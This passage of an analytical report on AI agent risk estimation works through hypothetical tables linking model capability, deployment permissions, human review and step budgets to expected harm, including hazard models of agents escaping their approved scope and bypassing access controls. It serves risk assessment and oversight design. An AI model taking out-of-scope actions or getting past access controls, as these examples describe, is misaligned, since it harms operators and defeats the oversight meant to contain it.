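The zero isn't very surprising, though, since an agent can't take an action that doesn't exist. A rule that set the risk equal to the smallest factor would also give zero, so the result doesn't show that the factors multiply. The two rules differ when factors are partly present. If an unsafe action is available in half of an agent's tasks instead of all of them, multiplication predicts half as many failures, while the smallest-factor rule may predict no change. Switching each condition fully on or off can't show which rule is right.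 For availability, at least, multiplication seems clearly right, because an agent with half as many opportunities should fail about half as often if nothing else changes.

Such an experiment cannot show whether the factors occur together in real deployments. The researchers set each condition themselves, so the presence of the unsafe action is independent of the absence of constraints. Similarly, an agricultural trial that gives some plots water, some fertiliser and some both can show how the two combine to affect the harvest, but not whether farmers who irrigate also tend to buy fertiliser.

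Anyone applying the 55 per cent figure needs to know how often real deployments meet both conditions. In the hypothetical case below, half of a company's deployments have an unsafe action available and half lack constraints. The last column includes only failures from the two conditions combined.

| How the two conditions are related | Deployments with both | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
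| Never occur together | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 25% | 13.75% |
| Always occur together | 50% | 27.5% |

The experiment fits all three rows equally well. In practice, broad access could come with either weaker or stronger safeguards. A company in a hurry might grant broad access and also fail to write any limits. But some users pay less attention to approval requests when the agent runs in a sandbox, which makes weak review more common where fewer harmful actions are possible.

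Two of the three conditions, the available action and the missing constraints, describe the deployment, while the third, pressure, mainly affects the model's propensity to act unsafely. None of them measures capability, so even fully understanding how they combine wouldn't show whether companies leave more unsafe actions open to stronger models.

### Conditioning on the whole configuration

In R-BED, Srivastava's proposed evaluation method, exposure is part of the configured system that all three terms of the formula refer to. R-BED fixes the deployment first and then estimates the steps within it. Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the earlier steps, but a single probability still combines several levels of deployment.

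An invented upgrade at one company shows the difference this makes:

| Configuration | Failures per task | Chance that a failure causes harm | Average harm | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old permissions | 2% | 5% | $10,000 | $10 |
| New model, old permissions | 1% | 5% | $10,000 | $5 |
| New model, wider permissions | 1% | 10% | $40,000 | $40 |

The new model fails half as often. If the company keeps its permissions the same, the upgrade halves the expected loss. If it responds to the better model by widening permissions, the expected loss quadruples, because failures more often reach something valuable. Combining the new model's failure rate with the old figures for harm would give $5 in both cases. Under R-BED, that is a mistake in the third row, because the three terms would no longer describe the same system.

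The formula gives the expected loss per use of a configuration, so the number of uses must be supplied separately. If the company in the third row also doubles the number of tasks, its total expected loss is eight times what it was before the upgrade, rather than four times.

R-BED also takes the configuration as given. An assessor writing before the upgrade can't choose the right row because the new model's permissions aren't known yet. The expected loss is $22.50 per task if the company is equally likely to keep its permissions or widen them, and $36.50 if it is 90 per cent likely to widen them. Estimating that probability requires evidence about how this company, or others like it, changed permissions after earlier upgrades.

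## Ways to build the link into an estimate

### Estimating each deployment class separately

An estimator can remove most of the averaging error by splitting use into deployment classes, estimating every factor within each class, and adding the results. As Srivastava notes, the sum gives the right expected total even if the classes tend to fail together, as long as no loss is counted in more than one class.

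*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) identifies a deployment by its model version, agent framework, tools, credentials, operating environment, owner and date, so an agent with read-only credentials in a sandbox and the same agent with production credentials count as separate deployments. Splitting on every item would leave most classes with only a handful of tasks, so an estimator has to choose which items to use. Access and human review usually matter most. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has a five-step scale for review. At the first step, a person approves every action. At the second, actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes. At the third, a person reads the logs once a day, at the fourth they see only exceptions, and at the fifth nobody reviews individual actions.

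In a hypothetical example, a company runs a million AI tasks a year, divided into four classes. The harm is that an agent bypasses an access control and copies or changes data outside its task. This takes some skill, unlike deleting a database, so the agent's capability affects how often it succeeds.

| Deployment class | Tasks per year | Attempts per 100,000 tasks | Attempts nobody stops | Success of those attempts | Events per year |
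|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with document search | 800,000 | 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Supervised coding | 150,000 | 10 | 40% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Unattended coding | 40,000 | 50 | 80% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Production operations | 10,000 | 50 | 50% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | | | 5.0 |

Unattended coding makes up 4 per cent of the tasks but accounts for 64 per cent of the expected events. Multiplying averages over all tasks would give only 1.6 events, about a third of the true total.

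For each class, the company needs a count of tasks, a rate of attempts, a test of how many attempts its reviewers or monitors stop, and a success rate measured with that class's own tools. Small classes rarely supply enough data. Srivastava calculates that it takes 2,995 trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, so four classes would need nearly 12,000 trials. The averaging error can also remain within a class that mixes strong and weak models. And if a coding agent passes a password to an operations agent, the same event may be counted in both classes. If every event in the smaller of the last two classes were also counted in the larger, their 3.2 and 1.0 events would total 3.2.

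The table also can't show what would happen if the company changed the rules for a class, for example by ending supervision of the second one. Reviewers there now stop nine of the 15 attempts a year, and the logs don't show how many of those nine would have succeeded. If they succeeded as often as the other six, the class would have 1.5 events a year without supervision. But reviewers may stop the clumsiest attempts or the most dangerous ones, so judging from the logs alone, the number could be anywhere from 0.6 to 9.6.

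Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study this problem for approval gates, which let an agent's command run, refuse it or end the run. A company can often assess a stricter gate by replaying old logs and marking where the gate would have ended each run. It can't do the same for a looser gate, because the log stops where the agent would have carried on. The researchers had a similar problem testing two gates that refuse a risky command but let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 runs couldn't settle whether either gate was acceptable. Saving the state of the blocked runs and rerunning only those led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many agent calls. A company that may loosen its review later would therefore benefit from saving those states now.

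### Estimating capability first, then exposure

A forecaster can list the capability levels that next year's model might have, give each a probability, and estimate how much exposure the company would grant a model at each level. The forecast is the average risk over all the combinations of capability and exposure, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose next year's model is equally likely to double the success rate in every class or leave it unchanged. If it doubles, the managers see a 60 per cent chance that they will double the number of tasks, a 30 per cent chance that they will keep it the same, and a 10 per cent chance that they will halve it while they investigate. Average exposure in that case is 1.55 times today's, so the company should expect 5.0 × 2 × 1.55 = 15.5 events. If capability and exposure both stay the same, it should expect 5.0. The forecast is the average of the two,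 about 10.3.

This method suits abrupt decisions because a forecaster can give them their own probability. For example, a company may widen permissions steadily for several models and then withhold the next one, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The best data are records of earlier model upgrades, but most companies have had only a few, and each may have coincided with a new product or a change in default settings. Managers can be asked directly how much autonomy they would grant a more capable model, but they may describe the policy they intend rather than the habits of staff who approve requests without reading them. If asked how many unattended tasks they expect next year, they will average over all the models that might arrive, so their answers won't show how the number depends on capability.

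### Making exposure a function of capability

A single number, the elasticity γ, replaces these separate judgements. The estimator starts from today's risk in each class, forecasts the factor k by which success rates will grow, and multiplies exposure by k^γ. Risk therefore grows by a factor of k^(1+γ). The estimator then repeats the calculation for a range of γ values.

In the company's case, let exposure be the number of tasks in each class, and let k be 2.

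| Expected events per year | Today | γ = −1 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with document search | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Supervised coding | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Unattended coding | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 12.8 |
| Production operations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Growth in risk | | × 1 | × 2 | × 2.8 | × 4 |

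The elasticity probably differs between classes. If only unattended tasks double and the other classes stay the same size, the total is 16.4 events. The number of tasks across the whole company grows by only 4 per cent, which suggests an elasticity of about 0.06, but applying that figure to every class would give a forecast of 10.4 events. A single elasticity would have to be 0.71 to give 16.4, because the total depends on growth in exposure weighted by the risk of each class.

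To see which input matters most, the estimator can start from the forecast of 14.1 events and change one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Expected events |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in unattended coding, per 100,000 tasks | 10 to 250 | 6.9 to 50 |
| Elasticity | −1 to 1 | 5 to 20 |
| Growth in success rates | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 9.2 to 19.8 |
| Unattended attempts nobody stops | 60% to 100% | 11.9 to 16.4 |
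| Chat tasks per year today | 400,000 to 1.6 million | 13.9 to 14.7 |

The risk estimate is most sensitive to the rate of attempts in unattended coding, which has a wide range because propensity figures transfer poorly from tests to real use. But if every class has the same elasticity, an error in that rate changes today's risk and next year's by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the forecast growth. Growth depends most on the elasticity, which can leave risk unchanged or quadruple it. A company deciding whether its present risk is tolerable should measure attempts first. To judge whether an upgrade will increase that risk, it should look more closely at how it changed autonomy and permissions after the last one.

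*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) defines a related elasticity, the percentage change in expected loss when automation rises by 1 per cent. An estimator can multiply this elasticity by the percentage rise in automation that accompanies a 1 per cent rise in capability to get automation's contribution to γ. For example, if the elasticity is 2 and automation rises by 0.25 per cent, the contribution is 0.5. Srivastava and Sah leave measuring the elasticity to future work.

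They also assume that a system's failure rate doesn't depend on how much a company automates. That may be reasonable for one system, but their results imply that a cost-minimising company should automate more when the system fails less. Failure rates and automation would then be correlated across systems, so their formula should be applied to each system separately and not to averages.

Fitting γ requires measurements of capability and exposure over the same period, and the fitted value may not hold for the next period. In the earlier example of Choi's model, the elasticity of total exposure is 0.8 as capability rises from 1 to 4 and 1.35 as it rises from 4 to 9. The method also fails when a quantity reaches its maximum. In production operations, 40 per cent of unstopped attempts already succeed, so the success rate there can't grow by more than a factor of 2.5.

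### Treating exposure as time at risk

The methods so far use a rate per task, which goes out of date when tasks get longer. A hazard model instead follows a run step by step. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) allows a run to end in three ways. The agent can complete the task as approved, stop safely by declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a person, or escape its scope. An escape occurs when one of the agent's actions has an effect outside what the operator approved. If none of these happens, the run continues until it reaches its budget, the maximum number of steps, which is the measure of exposure.

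A hazard is the chance that a run ends in a particular way at a given step, if it has lasted that long. Let *s* be the hazard of completion, *g* the hazard of a safe stop and *e* the hazard of an escape. Bouke splits the last one:

e = a × b

Here *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope at that step, and *b* is the chance that the attempt takes effect, which depends heavily on permissions and isolation. To escape at step *t*, a run has to survive the *t* − 1 steps before it. If the hazards stay constant and add up to *h*, the chance of that is (1 − h)^(t−1) × e. Adding this up over a budget of K steps gives:

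chance of escape = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose an agent tries something out of scope in 0.2 per cent of steps and half of those attempts take effect, so *e* is 0.1 per cent. On an ordinary task, *s* is 1.5 per cent and *g* is 0.4 per cent. On an impossible task, *s* is zero.

| Budget | Chance of escape, ordinary task | Chance of escape, impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 3.2% | 4.4% |
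| 100 steps | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| 200 steps | 4.9% | 12.7% |
| No limit | 5.0% | 20.0% |

Multiplying 0.1 per cent by 200 steps would give 20 per cent, about four times too high for the ordinary task, because most runs of that task end long before step 200. For the same reason, raising the budget from 100 to 200 steps adds little risk on ordinary tasks but a lot on impossible ones. Six of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed involved tasks the agent couldn't complete within its scope, and the reports on nine others were unclear about whether it could.

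Capability affects the estimate mainly through the completion hazard, *s*. If a better model doubles *s* to 3 per cent, it finishes sooner, and the chance of escape within 200 steps falls from 4.9 to 2.9 per cent. If the deployer then gives it tasks hard enough to bring *s* back to 1.5 per cent, the chance of escape returns to 4.9 per cent.

The model also gives the largest step budget that keeps risk within a chosen limit. If the limit is a 2 per cent chance of escape on the ordinary task, the budget is 25 steps. If the company widens permissions so that every out-of-scope attempt takes effect, *b* rises from 0.5 to 1 and the budget falls to 11 steps. A deployer could use this to decide how much to shorten runs when it grants more access.

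The method needs a log of every step, showing how each run ended and whether the environment blocked each out-of-scope attempt or let it through. Bouke audited 102 agent evaluations and found that none reported everything necessary. Only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 79 didn't separate running out of budget from failing. Hazards measured with one budget may not apply to another, because an agent that knows it has 200 steps may behave differently from one that knows it has 50. Also, *a* and *b* aren't fully separate, because an agent with more access has more things to try.

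### When the estimate changes the exposure

Deployers decide how much exposure to allow, and they may read the risk estimate before deciding. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. An election forecast that changes turnout is a familiar example.

Suppose the company's new model would cause 10 events a year at today's exposure. After reading an estimate of *r* events, the managers multiply exposure by 2 − r/10. They double it if the estimate is zero, leave it alone if the estimate is 10, and stop using the model if it is 20. The number of events that follows is:

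10 × (2 − r/10) = 20 − r

If the assessor estimates 4 events, the managers are reassured and expand use by 60 per cent, and 16 events follow. If the assessor reports 16 next time, the managers cut exposure to 40 per cent of its original level, and 4 events follow. An assessor who always reports last year's outcome will alternate between 4 and 16 and be wrong every year.

Only an estimate of 10 comes true. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable and work out when repeated updating leads to one. In the example, it would if the managers reacted half as strongly. Starting from 4, the estimates would then be 13, 8.5, 10.75 and so on, approaching 10. A stable estimate isn't necessarily a good outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the prediction even if a better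 choice exists. Ten events a year would be a stable estimate even if the company could tolerate only five.

Sometimes no estimate is stable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) writes the condition for a stable probability forecast as p = f(p), where f(p) is the true probability once people have reacted to the forecast p. Suppose the managers double exposure if the estimate is below 12 events and halve it otherwise. Any estimate below 12 then leads to 20 events and any other estimate leads to 5, so any single number the assessor reports will be wrong.

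A deployer could instead hold risk constant by halving exposure whenever capability doubles, which is the elasticity of −1 in the worked forecast. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system along these lines, which continually estimates a deployed AI system's risk and restricts its use of models, data and hardware to stay within a risk budget. But such a deployer holds only the *estimated* risk constant. If success rates double but the deployer estimates a rise of only 50 per cent, it cuts exposure by a third, and the true number of events rises from 5 to 6.7.

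Holding risk constant also requires someone with the authority to cut back a deployment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses published safety frameworks and regulations to reconstruct how a typical frontier developer governs its internal agents. The reconstruction includes a named role that can expand a deployment's scope but none that can reduce it. Developers may well have such a role without publishing it. If they don't, exposure grows after a reassuring estimate, and no one can reduce it after an alarming one. In the first example, the company would go from 10 events to 16 after the reassuring estimate and stay there.

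Srivastava's evaluation method has a rule that would limit this damage. If a change means that some evidence needs a new test, the company can keep using that evidence until a set deadline to justify what it already allows, but not to justify wider authority. Many small changes could still add up without triggering a test, and Srivastava acknowledges that the method doesn't yet model this. Permissions often grow this way, through allow-rules added one by one.

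### One number or a figure for each permission level

The threshold example has no correct single number, but the assessor could truthfully report all three outcomes: 10 events at today's exposure, 20 if the company doubles it and 5 if the company halves it. These statements remain true whatever the managers decide. Reporting risk by permission level works the same way. In the worked example, the four classes can serve as levels:

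| Permission level | Events per 100,000 tasks today | If success rates double |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with document search | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Supervised coding | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Unattended coding | 8 | 16 |
| Production operations | 10 | 20 |

The table doesn't need an elasticity because it doesn't forecast how many tasks each level will have. A manager can see from it that moving 10,000 tasks from supervised to unattended coding adds about 0.8 events a year now and 1.5 with the better model, which the overall total of 5.0 doesn't show. A breakdown also helps in choosing safeguards, because *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments.

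The levels have to describe what the company allows, not how capable the model is. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, likewise says its own scale of independence is neither a capability score nor a measure of risk. The assessor therefore has to re-estimate the risk at each level for every new model.

The case for a single number is that someone has to be accountable for the total. If the company moves 40,000 tasks from supervised to unattended coding, the expected number of events rises from 5.0 to 8.0, yet no figure in the table changes. A board or regulator comparing the reports from before and after the move level by level would conclude that nothing had changed. People outside the company also bear the total harm, however the company divides it among levels.

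Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives an overall rating for misalignment. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, it also separates eight routes to catastrophe and distinguishes internal from external use. It argues that external use carries less risk, partly because there is less external use and customers are more cautious. That argument depends on how customers behave, so a customer planning to be less cautious would learn more from a rating for each level of access than from the overall rating.

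It is better to publish both the rates for each level and a total for a stated mix of tasks, with the rates first. If the mix changes, readers can recalculate the total.

### Whether elasticities are known well enough to use

Estimates of the elasticity from usage data range from about zero for the median Claude Code turn to around 3 for output inside OpenAI. None of them isolates the effect of capability, so a forecast built on one is arguably guesswork. But leaving the elasticity out also assumes a value for it, because holding exposure constant while capability doubles sets γ to exactly zero. The resulting forecast of 10 events then omits any uncertainty about γ.

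Assuming zero elasticity understates expected exposure even when zero is the middle of the range. If every elasticity from −1 to 1 is equally likely, doubling capability multiplies exposure by 1.08 on average, because positive elasticities raise exposure more than negative ones reduce it. The forecast is then 10.8 events, close to the 10 forecast with zero elasticity. For a harm whose success rate grows tenfold, exposure multiplies by about 2.1 on average, so assuming zero would give less than half the correct expected risk.

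A wide range can still be enough for a decision. Suppose the company can tolerate 12 events a year. The forecast is 10 × 2^γ, which reaches 12 when the elasticity γ is 0.26, so the managers only need to judge whether theirs is above or below that. Most of their risk comes from unattended coding, so the most relevant evidence is growth in long unsupervised runs, and most of the estimates for that are above 0.26.

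The objection is stronger for catastrophic harms. Carlucci and colleagues argue that quantitative modelling of loss of control fails at every stage, because researchers have no established way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic cases to count and no mature tests of propensity. Multiplying a made-up baseline by 2.8 gives an estimate that is just as unfounded. An assessor without a sound baseline can still say whether exposure is rising or falling and which permissions the conclusion assumes.

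Unlike an outside forecaster, a deployer can also reduce the uncertainty by fixing the exposure in advance. If the company caps unattended coding at 40,000 tasks a year and keeps the same permissions and review, the elasticity for that class is zero. Doubling capability then doubles the class's risk to 6.4 events, and that figure holds while the cap stays in place.
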